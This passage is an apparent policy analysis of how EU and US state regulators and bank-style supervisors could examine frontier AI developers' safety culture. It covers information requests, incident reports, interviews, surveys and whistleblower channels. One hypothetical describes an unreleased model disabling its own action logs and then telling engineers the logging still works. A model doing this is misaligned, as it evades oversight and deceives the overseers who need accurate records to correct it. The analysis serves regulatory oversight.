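The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing, which could affect any case the Commission brings.

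The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes an implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that would apply if the Commission opened a case. It governs how the Commission opens and closes proceedings that may end in a fine, a company's written observations on preliminary findings, and its access to the Commission's file. Article 91 requires none of this before the Commission asks for information, so the power can be used for supervision as well as investigation. The AI Office has arguably used it for both. The August requests asked a range of companies about their general practices, which resembles supervision. The later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern particular events and look more like an investigation.

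### Can a request cover culture?

The AI Act does not mention safety culture, but the Code of Practice does in its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk. Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign the chapter undertake to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate steps to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. The measure lists seven example indicators, and the table below pairs each one with records that the AI Office might request.

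| Indicator of a healthy risk culture | Records that could help to verify it | What the records would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Messages to staff and slides from company meetings | Whether staff believe the leaders mean it |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Minutes of release decisions, written objections and the replies | Whether silence reflects agreement or fear |
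| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Bonus criteria, reporting lines and promotion decisions | Informal rewards and pressure |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff feel able to raise concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Questionnaires, response rates and full results | Whether staff trusted the promise of anonymity |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports | Case logs, with dates and outcomes | Concerns that nobody reported |
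| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | The policy and the annual notices | Very little |
| The company does not retaliate against workers who disclose information about systemic risks | Personnel files, severance agreements and legal claims | Subtle penalties, such as worse assignments |

Officials can settle the sixth indicator almost completely from documents, but a company could send every employee an excellent policy each year and still have a culture in which nobody dares to use it. Documents are more useful for examining incentives. If product managers earn a bonus for launching on time, and the people who test for dangerous capabilities report to those managers, officials can identify the conflict of interest from the documents before they speak to anyone.

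Surveys would be valuable too, but the AI Office would be relying on the company's own, whereas Laker's panel could run one itself. The AI Office could at least ask for the results by team, because a high average might conceal an unhappy group of safety testers. In a very small team, though, these results could identify individuals, and the company could reasonably object to providing them.

There is a good argument that evidence about culture is "necessary" for assessing the compliance of a company that has signed the chapter. Such a company relies on the Code, including Measure 8.3, to show that it meets its duties under Article 55, so the AI Office needs this evidence to check the claim. The company might reply that the indicators are only examples, and that it can meet the measure without running a survey. That is a fair reading of the text, but the company would still have to explain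 how it promotes a healthy risk culture, and the AI Office could ask for the records behind the explanation. None of the subjects that Virkkunen has named publicly is culture as such, so the argument remains untested.

The position of companies outside the Code is less clear. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and the Commission's first list of signatories, in August of that year, included no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Providers that do not sign must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines for providers that non-signatories might receive more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about how they meet their duties.

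More requests would not necessarily let the AI Office learn more about a company's culture. A company that has not signed the Code can point out that it never agreed to promote a risk culture and that Article 55 does not require one. The AI Office's best response is probably that a company cannot mitigate a risk if warnings never reach the people who decide on a release. This would justify requesting minutes and records of how staff escalated concerns, but demanding the results of a staff survey would be harder to justify. A company that signs the Code may therefore have to answer more searching questions about its culture than one that refuses.

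### Records that officials do not know about

A company with a clear duty to answer still has to provide only what officials request. Suppose engineers at a developer ran a test for dangerous capabilities five times, adjusting the settings until the score fell below the company's threshold, and one of them complained about it in a chat channel. The AI Office then asks for the final test report. The company sends it, complete and accurate, but officials learn nothing about the four earlier runs or the complaint. They would have uncovered the problem if they had thought to request the results of every run.

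Article 91 makes this harder because each request must specify the information required. The Commission can presumably describe a category of documents, as a British regulator can, but if the category is very broad, the company could object that much of it is unnecessary for assessing compliance. If a document the company chose to send mentions an earlier test, a Commission official has to write another request and wait for the reply. An American bank examiner who sees such a mention can ask for the test the same day.

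Some important facts are never written down. People often settle a disagreement about a launch by talking, and a company that expects requests may write less down or delete its chat messages sooner. Article 91 does not require companies to preserve records. The Code helps a little. Under Measure 10.1, signatories should keep track of the key decisions in their assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. This makes it more likely that some record of a decision will exist, but people who know that a regulator may read their notes have a reason to leave out the argument that preceded the decision. The AI Office can ask in writing who objected and why, but the answer will give the company's account of the disagreement.

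The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organisations, made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, written with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. As Uuk summarises it, the letter argues that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, such as how much computing power they used and what their evaluations found, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. Officials could check some evaluation results by testing the model, a power described on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, but no comparable test exists for a company's statement that its staff feel free to object.

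The AI Office has some ways to find out what to ask for. Mätzler notes that it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other providers' models. If an employee gives officials the title and date of a memo, they can replace a vague question with one that is hard to evade. Officials could also ask in stages, first requesting a list of the committees that review releases and the reports those committees receive, then choosing several reviews and asking for all the papers. Because the officials pick the sample, the company cannot offer only its most careful decisions. Article 91 does not appear to prevent this, provided each request relates to compliance.

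The AI Act has no clear equivalent of the British rule that a bank must tell its regulator, without being asked, what the regulator would reasonably expect to know. Article 53 obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission "as necessary", but this probably does not extend to matters the Commission has never raised. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without waiting for a request, but if managers cut a safety test short to meet a launch date and nobody is harmed, that is not a serious incident under the Act.

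## Reports that developers must file under US state laws

The AI Office can request most things relevant to compliance, but it has to know what to ask for. Laws in California, New York and Illinois avoid this problem by specifying what frontier AI developers must report to the state and when. Their weakness is that they contain very little about what officials can do when a filing raises questions.

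US banks also file reports with their regulators, including a quarterly "call report" on their finances. Since 2022 they have had to notify regulators within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious computer-security incident. The federal rule does not prescribe what the notice must contain, and a phone call is enough. Regulators can accept so little detail because an examiner can ask for the system logs and talk to the engineers afterwards. A state official who cannot do that depends much more on what the developer chose to write.

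### What the three laws require

The laws share a "core regulatory template", according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by evading its developer's control.

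The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework on ten subjects, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how its internal governance makes sure that staff follow the process. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

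A large developer must also comply with its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. If a developer commits in its framework to having a safety committee review every release, skipping a review breaks the law. This gives anyone assessing a developer's culture a firmer standard than a voluntary policy does, although a developer can protect itself by promising less.

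New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles each subject. The framework and audit duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) do not begin until January 2028.

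Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A company may use a powerful model in its own research well before releasing it, and no other regular filing covers that period. But a summary can leave out disagreement among staff, as can a company's answer to the AI Office.

New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the required contents: the company's names and offices, its main owners, and three contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a large developer. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law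 Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of confidential filings | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to believe so |
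| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for reporting failures | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
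| Express power to demand answers or underlying records | None | None, but the office can add reporting rules | None, apart from requesting the redacted audit report |
| Express power to summon people or enter premises | None | None | None |

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalties in the table apply only to large ones.

### What an incident report would reveal

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to maintain its own software. The model switches off a program that records its actions, then reports to engineers that the program is still working. An engineer notices the missing logs and tells her manager, who is preparing a launch and suggests waiting to see whether it happens again. It happens again two weeks later, and the security team takes over.

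All three laws treat this kind of deception as a critical safety incident if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is the only one of the four reportable incident types that does not require actual harm. The company first judges whether the risk was great enough. If its managers decide that it was not, they file nothing, and the state does not learn that they made this decision.

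If the company does report the incident, it gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The California and New York reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use. An assessor would learn that the model deceived its developer and that the company took this seriously enough to report it. The report need not include the engineer's first warning or the manager's reply. The assessor also would not learn whether the launch went ahead on time, or whether the engineer's colleagues thought she had been right to speak up.

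If a company reports an incident several weeks after it happened, either the company was slow to notice or somebody noticed and the news was slow to spread within the company. The assessor cannot tell which from the report. The deadline in New York and Illinois depends on when the "developer" learned the relevant facts, but the statutes do not specify whose knowledge counts. The company in this example probably missed the deadline if the engineer's knowledge counts, but may have met it if only senior managers' knowledge does. The second reading would give a company more time to report if bad news rarely reaches its senior managers.

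An official could find good questions to ask by reading the report with the company's other filings. The framework might name the people whom the engineer's manager should have told, and the previous internal-use summary might show that the company had dismissed the same risk. The company may file an amended report if it discovers more, but it does not have to, even if it discovers that managers ignored a warning.

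All three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, for good security reasons. As a result, the public cannot help find omissions, and an employee who remembers the first warning of an incident cannot look up whether the company's report mentioned it.

### Follow-up by the agencies

Each agency must review the incident reports it receives, but none of the three laws expressly lets it require answers to questions about them. Officials can still ask informally. In New York and Illinois, the contacts named in the disclosure statement are responsible for "receiving inquiries", but that does not require them to answer. Officials have slightly more leverage over a vague internal-use summary, because the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to send a "compliant" document. That would get them a better summary, but not the records behind it.

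Lawmakers largely intended this. California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California State Assembly committee analysis describes its successor, SB 53, as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. New York gave up a more useful power that appeared in an early 2025 text published by the New York State Senate. That text would have required a developer to show the attorney general its unredacted safety protocol on request, and to keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The final version sends reports to the new office instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A developer that redacts its published framework must keep the redacted passages for five years, but the amended act does not require it to show them to the office.

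The New York office could partly fill this gap by making rules. It may consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident. A rule could require developers to follow each incident report with a timeline showing who first noticed the problem, whom they told and what managers decided. In the example above, the timeline would reveal the engineer's warning if the company answered honestly.

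New York could also try adding a question to the disclosure statement about who has authority to stop a release, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Illinois, whose law has similar wording, could do the same. A developer might object that the phrase covers only administrative details like those the statute lists.

### New York's bank examiners

Developers file disclosure statements with New York's Department of Financial Services under the RAISE Act, but the act does not let the department examine them as it examines banks. Under the state's Banking Law, the department's examiners can go through a state-chartered bank's books and question its officers under oath. These powers apply to banks and other financial firms that the department supervises, and filing a disclosure statement does not make a developer one of them. The RAISE Act is part of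 the General Business Law.

The department's cybersecurity rule has the same limit. The *Second Amendment to Part 500 of Title 23* (New York Department of Financial Services, 2022) relies on the state's financial services, banking and insurance laws, and the rule covers firms that need a licence or similar authorisation under them. If an AI developer obtained a licence to transmit money, the department could examine its money transmission business, but the licence would be weak grounds for asking about a safety test.

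Under the amended RAISE Act, the department has broad rulemaking authority but narrower enforcement authority, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes both as broad. The office can impose penalties itself only for problems with disclosure statements and unpaid fees, while the attorney general has to sue over a missing incident report or a breach of a developer's framework. The Financial Services Law also gives the department's superintendent some subpoena powers, which the department might argue extend to the RAISE Act. Nobody has tested that argument, since the act is not yet in force.

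Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Officials could then check whether a developer had described the same incident differently in different states.

### What attorneys general can demand

State attorneys general can demand much more than the agencies that receive the reports, through powers that predate these laws. California's Government Code lets the attorney general, as head of a state department, inspect records, ask written questions and subpoena documents and witnesses. The state's Supreme Court held in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) that a department may investigate on suspicion alone, or just to check that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must be relevant and reasonably specific, and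 if a company refuses, the attorney general must ask a court to enforce it.

California's attorney general could demand an engineer's message to her manager without first proving a violation. The Office of Emergency Services may be able to do the same, because the Government Code gives its director the powers of a department head. SB 53 does not mention such a power, and an emergency agency has little obvious interest in using it.

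In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in a business. Courts expect some basis for the inquiry and a reasonable connection between it and the documents. A late incident report could supply that basis, although a company might argue that one late report is not "repeated" illegality. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state therefore intends to have staff who could use this power.

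The Illinois attorney general has a clear power under the state's consumer fraud act to demand records and sworn answers. The attorney general need only suspect deceptive or unfair business practices, or believe that investigating would be in the public interest. However, SB 315 does not make violations of its requirements consumer fraud, so the attorney general would probably need a connection to customers, such as a misleading public claim about safety.

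In all three states, the attorney general can also sue a large developer for violating the AI law and use the ordinary procedures of a lawsuit to obtain documents and testimony, though the company's lawyers will have prepared its witnesses by then.

These powers would be strong enough to uncover what happened in the example. They are less suited to studying a company's culture over time, because an attorney general has many industries to police and usually needs a reason to pick one company. California's law may allow an inquiry into a launch at which nothing went wrong, but it is hard to imagine an attorney general opening one. Bank examiners review such routine decisions all the time, and these decisions would show an assessor whether staff normally raise objections or only do so after an accident.

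### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all three laws through pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do this for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

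A Senate draft followed in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Officials would need to know a good deal about a model and its developer to use that power sensibly. For anyone interested in safety culture, the information powers in such a bill would matter more than the loss of the state filings.

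Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* noted. The White House wants to stop the state laws, but a president cannot repeal them by executive order. Addicting Info treats a lawsuit over Colorado's AI law as the test case. No court is known to have blocked the California, New York or Illinois law by early December 2026.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a confidentiality clause in such a contract might excuse the developer from reporting some incidents to the state.

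The California, New York and Illinois laws all let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by complying with federal requirements that the state has designated as equivalent. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, but California and Illinois would not, so their officials could stop receiving incident reports even if Congress did not override the state laws.

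## Questioning executives and employees

Officials can learn from an incident report that a model deceived its developer, but they would have to talk to the engineer who noticed it to learn why she did not press her warning. Bank supervisors can usually require such an interview. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models give the AI Office no express power to interview anyone, even by consent. US state attorneys general can subpoena a developer's staff, but they usually need a specific reason.

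### Three kinds of questioning

Laws on questioning differ in how much choice they give the person being questioned. In a compelled interview, the person must attend and answer. Under a narrower duty, a supervised company's staff must explain matters that officials are examining. Anyone may refuse a voluntary interview.

Under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator with good reason can appoint investigators to look into a bank's business, even if it suspects no breach. Section 171 lets the investigators require the bank and people connected with it, including current and former employees, to attend and answer questions. If the regulator suspects certain kinds of misconduct, section 172 lets the investigators require the same of outsiders whose evidence is necessary or expedient. Everyday supervision is less formal, but the Financial Conduct Authority's conduct rules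 require most bank staff to be open and cooperative with regulators.

Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code lets examiners question a national bank's officers and agents under oath as part of an ordinary examination, without opening an investigation. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act is broader, because it lets supervisory officials demand information and requires people to give any cooperation the officials can reasonably demand.

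Under Article 11 of its regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2013), the European Central Bank (ECB) must first adopt a decision to investigate. It can then require written or oral explanations from a bank's staff and from firms that do outsourced work for the bank. It can interview anyone else only if they agree. A current risk officer must therefore give explanations when asked, but one who resigned last month can probably decline.

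*Investigatory powers and procedural safeguards* (Luchtman and Vervaele, 2017), a Utrecht University study, compares the powers of four EU authorities. When the Commission interviews a manager by consent in a competition case, it cannot penalise her for refusing or for giving misleading answers. But if its inspectors ask her the same question while inspecting her company's offices, a misleading answer can lead to a penalty. The EU's anti-fraud office may interview anyone, but only EU officials and other EU staff have an express duty to cooperate.

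Competition inspectors may ask only for explanations of facts or documents related to their inspection. Article 11 does not limit the ECB in this way. So an ECB supervisor could more easily ask a trader how her manager reacts to bad news, provided the answer serves the ECB's tasks.

| Regime | Whom officials can question | Duty to answer | What officials need first |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK banks, sections 171 and 172 | The bank and its current and former staff; outsiders in some misconduct cases | Yes | A formal appointment of investigators |
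| US national banks | Officers and agents | Yes, under oath if the examiner chooses | An ordinary examination |
| Dutch banks | Anyone sufficiently involved in the matter | Yes, within reason | A supervisory purpose |
| ECB, Article 11 | Staff and outsourcing firms; anyone else | Yes for staff and outsourcing firms; others may refuse | A decision to investigate |
| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 22 | Anyone | No | An investigation |
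| AI Act, rules on models | Nobody specified | No | No interview procedure exists |
| AI Act, Article 75a (AI systems only) | Staff of the company under inspection | Officials may ask for explanations; misleading answers risk a fine | An inspection |
| State attorneys general | Witnesses under subpoena | Yes, if a court enforces the subpoena | A relevant inquiry and, in New York, some basis for it |

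### The missing power in the AI Act

Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act, which set out how the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, do not provide for interviews. The articles, which Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists by title, cover monitoring, alerts from the scientific panel, requests for information, model evaluations, corrective measures and providers' procedural rights.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed procedural rules but does not add such a power. It lets the European Commission ask for the same access to a model that the provider's employees have. Even a company that faces a fine responds to the preliminary findings in writing, in at most 50 pages, and the regulation provides for no hearing at which officials could question its executives.

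Other recent EU laws do provide for interviews. Article 22 of the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest online platforms, lets the Commission interview anyone who consents and record the conversation. Prighter's *Power to carry out interviews and take statements* reproduces the text, which says the interviews must relate to the subject of an investigation. The Digital Services Act has a similar article. Officials hardly need a statutory power to request an interview, but an express one makes it clearer that the Commission may record what the person says and use it as evidence.

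Structured dialogue might make up for part of the omission. Before asking for access to a model, the AI Office may use such a dialogue to gather information about internal testing, safeguards and other procedures, according to the European Commission's text of Article 92. An interviewer would ask about the same subjects. Inviting a provider to a dialogue also restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine. Companies have a reason to take part, because under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can make binding any commitments a provider offers during a dialogue and then close the matter.

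However, the dialogue is with the provider, and no article requires the provider to accept the invitation or to send a particular person. A company would probably send its head of policy and a lawyer, who could describe the procedure for stopping a launch but might never have tried to use it.

A bolder reading of Article 91 would treat spoken answers as "information". British regulators have relied on a similar argument. *Comparison of the legal frameworks*, Luchtman and Vervaele's chapter in the Utrecht study, reports that the Financial Services Authority, the predecessor of the Financial Conduct Authority, obtained replies to oral questions under its power to require information. But that power extends to individual employees, and Article 91 does not. The Commission could ask a company to collect a signed statement from each member of a safety team, but even if the company agreed, the employees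 would be writing statements for their employer to read.

Recital 164 of the Act, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives requests for information and model evaluations as examples of how the AI Office can investigate. The word "including" leaves the list open, but the recital limits the office to the powers the Act provides. The recital is therefore a weak basis for compelling an individual to attend an interview.

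Since July 2026 the AI Office has been able to question staff about AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots rather than the models inside them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added this power to the AI Act. The office now has exclusive competence over systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says the exceptions include some systems used by police and financial institutions.

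The new provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, lets inspectors at a company's EU premises ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* likened the inspection powers in an earlier draft to those in competition law.

An inspector checking a developer's chatbot could therefore question an engineer in its Dublin office. The questions must relate to the subject of the inspection, so they would not normally cover a dispute over how the company tested the underlying model for dangerous capabilities. If the same flaw affected both the chatbot and the model, the engineer's answers might help with both. Article 75a allows officials to use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the rules on models. In practice, inspectors are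 also limited because many of the people who decide on releases at American developers work in California, where the inspectors have no right to enter.

### Whom to ask, and who is listening

Even a supervisor with strong powers can learn little from interviews if the company chooses the interviewees, because officials will mostly meet people who are good at describing its safety process. The Commonwealth Bank panel avoided this by selecting managers for its focus groups at random. At an AI developer, an assessor would also want to meet a tester whose results could have delayed a release, the manager who had to report them to the product team, and someone who recently resigned.

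Finding these people requires a staff list showing who worked on what. The AI Office could probably obtain one under Article 91 if it could connect the list to a duty under the Act, but it could then interview these people only if they agreed.

A power to question a company's staff can easily leave out junior employees. Senior executives can describe how a warning is supposed to reach them, but junior employees have seen what happens to warnings in practice. The US statute refers to a bank's officers and agents, whereas the ECB's power covers all staff. Contractors can easily be left out too, particularly if a developer hires another firm to look for dangerous behaviour in a model.

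Lawyers affect what people are willing to discuss. Luchtman and Vervaele found that lawyers play little part in the ECB's routine supervision of Dutch banks and rarely attend the Bank of Italy's interviews. At Consob, Italy's markets regulator, senior managers usually bring lawyers, who seldom intervene. Poland's financial regulator lets a lawyer question the interviewee after the official has finished. People are probably more likely to bring lawyers when they expect the interview to produce evidence for a penalty.

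The choice of lawyer can also affect what an employee says in an interview. In a UK competition case, she may choose an adviser who also acts for her employer. That may suit her if she and her employer have the same interests, but she is unlikely to criticise her manager in front of that adviser.

Employees will want to know whether their managers will learn what they said. The Dutch central bank reports patterns to a board, which makes it harder, though not impossible, to trace a remark to one person.

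The AI Office has less freedom to protect people who give it information in a case that may end in a fine. The Commission must give the company every document mentioned in its preliminary findings, with confidential passages removed. A few of the company's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they cannot share its contents with the company. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if the harm to the person who supplied it would outweigh the company's need to see it. These rules give the company a fair chance to defend itself, but a junior tester may still worry about being identified if only two people could have described a certain meeting.

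An assessor studying culture would therefore do better to talk to people well before any case begins. This is easier for a bank supervisor, who routinely meets staff, than for an official whose first contact with a company is a letter about an incident.

### Does compulsion make people more candid?

The evidence is thin and consists largely of supervisors' impressions. The Dutch central bank noticed that its interviewees were reserved, understandably, since people who must answer may say as little as they can, particularly if the interview could harm them or their employer. They may also have a limited right to silence.

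Compulsion can also make it easier for employees to speak. An employee who receives a summons can tell her manager that she had no choice, whereas one who volunteers for an interview has to explain why she went. A legal duty can override a promise of confidentiality, as it does when bank staff answer the ECB's questions. Staff at AI developers have had reason to worry about such promises. In 2024 OpenAI abandoned exit agreements under which former employees could have lost equity they had already earned if they criticised the company.

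A penalty for false answers is more useful for establishing what happened than for finding out what people think of it, because lies about events are easier to prove. If a manager denies receiving a warning and officials later find her reply to it, they can show that she lied. They are unlikely to find a document proving that she was insincere when she claimed to welcome dissent.

Banks also have reasons to cooperate besides the threat of a penalty. Luchtman and Vervaele point out that the companies the ECB supervises need its authorisation and constantly provide it with information, so cooperation is in their direct interest. Frontier AI developers need no licence from the AI Office. Without that continuing relationship, they can more easily refuse an invitation to talk, and a compelled interview is more likely to feel like the start of a prosecution.

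A supervisor would probably learn most if it had the power to require attendance and chose the interviewees, but conducted most of the conversation as if it were voluntary. Reluctant executives would have to attend, and junior staff would have an excuse to. Officials could save formal, recorded questioning for disputed facts.

### Could a law require a company to circulate a survey?

None of the laws compared here expressly obliges a company to distribute a regulator's questionnaire to its staff. The Dutch duty to cooperate comes closest, because a supervisor could reasonably ask for help in reaching staff as part of an inspection. The ECB can demand information from individuals who belong to a bank, so it could probably obtain a staff list and write to them directly. A bank that objected would have to explain why to the ECB, which also assesses its governance.

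The AI Office is in a weaker position. Article 91 obliges a provider to supply information, which is different from forwarding a questionnaire to its staff. Officials could ask for employees' contact details, but the provider might respond that these are not necessary for assessing its compliance. Inspectors using Article 75a could put written questions to staff, but the questions would have to concern an AI system, and employees would answer under their own names.

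Requiring employees to answer an anonymous survey would defeat much of its purpose, because officials would have to check who had responded, and staff might then doubt that their answers were anonymous. It would be better for the law to require the company to distribute the survey and let employees choose whether to answer.

A staff survey can mislead if replies are voluntary. Suppose 60% of an AI developer's staff respond, about the same rate as at the Commonwealth Bank, and 90% of those who reply say that they could object to a launch. The figure for the whole company could be between 54% and 94%, depending on what the other staff would have said. If they stayed silent because they were afraid, the survey would be most misleading at the companies with the worst cultures.

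The AI Office could partly avoid these difficulties by using the anonymous surveys that the Code of Practice encourages companies to run. Officials could suggest questions during a structured dialogue and request the results later. They should ask about events as well as feelings, because employees may answer yes to "Do you feel able to raise concerns?" out of politeness. It is harder to give an empty answer to a question such as "When did a concern last delay a release, and how did managers treat the person who raised it?"

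### Checking a promise that anyone can stop a launch

Suppose a developer says any employee can stop a model launch, but nobody has done so in two years. Perhaps no launch was dangerous enough to stop, or perhaps employees were afraid to stop one.

An assessor with the ECB's powers would first demand the written procedure, the record of its use and the messages in which managers explained it to staff. These might show that an employee must submit a form to the executive in charge of the launch, which would make the promise weaker than it sounds. They would also show whether the launch stops as soon as somebody submits the form or only after the executive agrees.

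The assessor would then survey employees with the company's cooperation. The survey might find, for example, that nine in ten employees know about the policy, but that only a third of the safety testers would use it in the week before a release. The company-wide result looks excellent, but the testers' result shows where the assessor should look. The testers may have good reasons for their answer. Some might prefer to settle a problem with a colleague before taking such a drastic step.

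The assessor would then pick one recent release, obtain a formal decision to investigate and speak separately to a tester, her manager, the product lead and the chief executive. The tester remembers telling her manager that a result worried her and she might stop the launch. Her manager remembers advising her to "raise a concern" instead, because stopping a launch would annoy everyone. The product lead did not hear about the conversation. The chief executive thinks nobody has used the policy because the company's ordinary safety checks work so well.

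All four could be telling the truth. Their accounts suggest that the policy exists but a manager's advice kept someone from using it. One conversation does not establish a pattern, so the assessor would look for messages from that week and ask people about other releases. Under the ECB's rules, a tester who had since left the company could refuse to take part, but a British investigator could require her to attend.

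The AI Office could complete much of the first step. It could use Article 91 to request the procedure and the record of its use, if the policy was relevant to how the company mitigated systemic risks. It could obtain survey results only if the company had run a survey that asked about stopping launches. It could not require the tester or her manager to attend an interview. If officials asked in writing whether any employee had tried to stop the release, the company could truthfully answer no.

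A launch that an employee stopped would be better evidence that the policy works, but officials might have trouble asking about it. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the Act does not cover a model it never released. Most companies would probably volunteer such an example, and officials could then ask for the records behind it.

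California's attorney general might be able to go further. If a large developer includes the promise in its published framework, SB 53 requires the company to keep it, and the attorney general could subpoena all four people. But the launch went ahead on time and caused no visible harm, so the attorney general would have little reason to investigate unless somebody complained.

### Whistleblowers as a partial substitute

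A developer's employees, such as testers, can complain to the AI Office through a whistleblower tool it opened in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and officials can use it to send follow-up questions without learning who the person is. This is the closest the office comes to interviewing a developer's employees, although the employee must make contact first and can stop replying at any time.

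EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers former workers and contractors as well as current employees. A tester in San Francisco who works for an American company might still find it hard to use European law against her employer.

California's SB 53 protects her more directly, though its special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A product manager who saw the same conversation would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The tester might hesitate too, because a manager's discouraging advice is not obviously a violation or a catastrophic danger. Yet assessors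 of culture often want to hear about this sort of minor episode long before it contributes to an accident.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for these employees. The company must update anyone who makes a report each month on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Records from the channel would show how long managers took to respond and whether they changed anything. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, but the information will be combined and anonymised, so outsiders may not be able to tell one developer from another.

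A small number of reports can be as hard to interpret as a policy on stopping launches that has never been used. Employees may have nothing to report, or they may expect their managers to look for the source. This has happened even in banking, which is closely supervised. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. A single report can also establish that something happened, but not how common it is.

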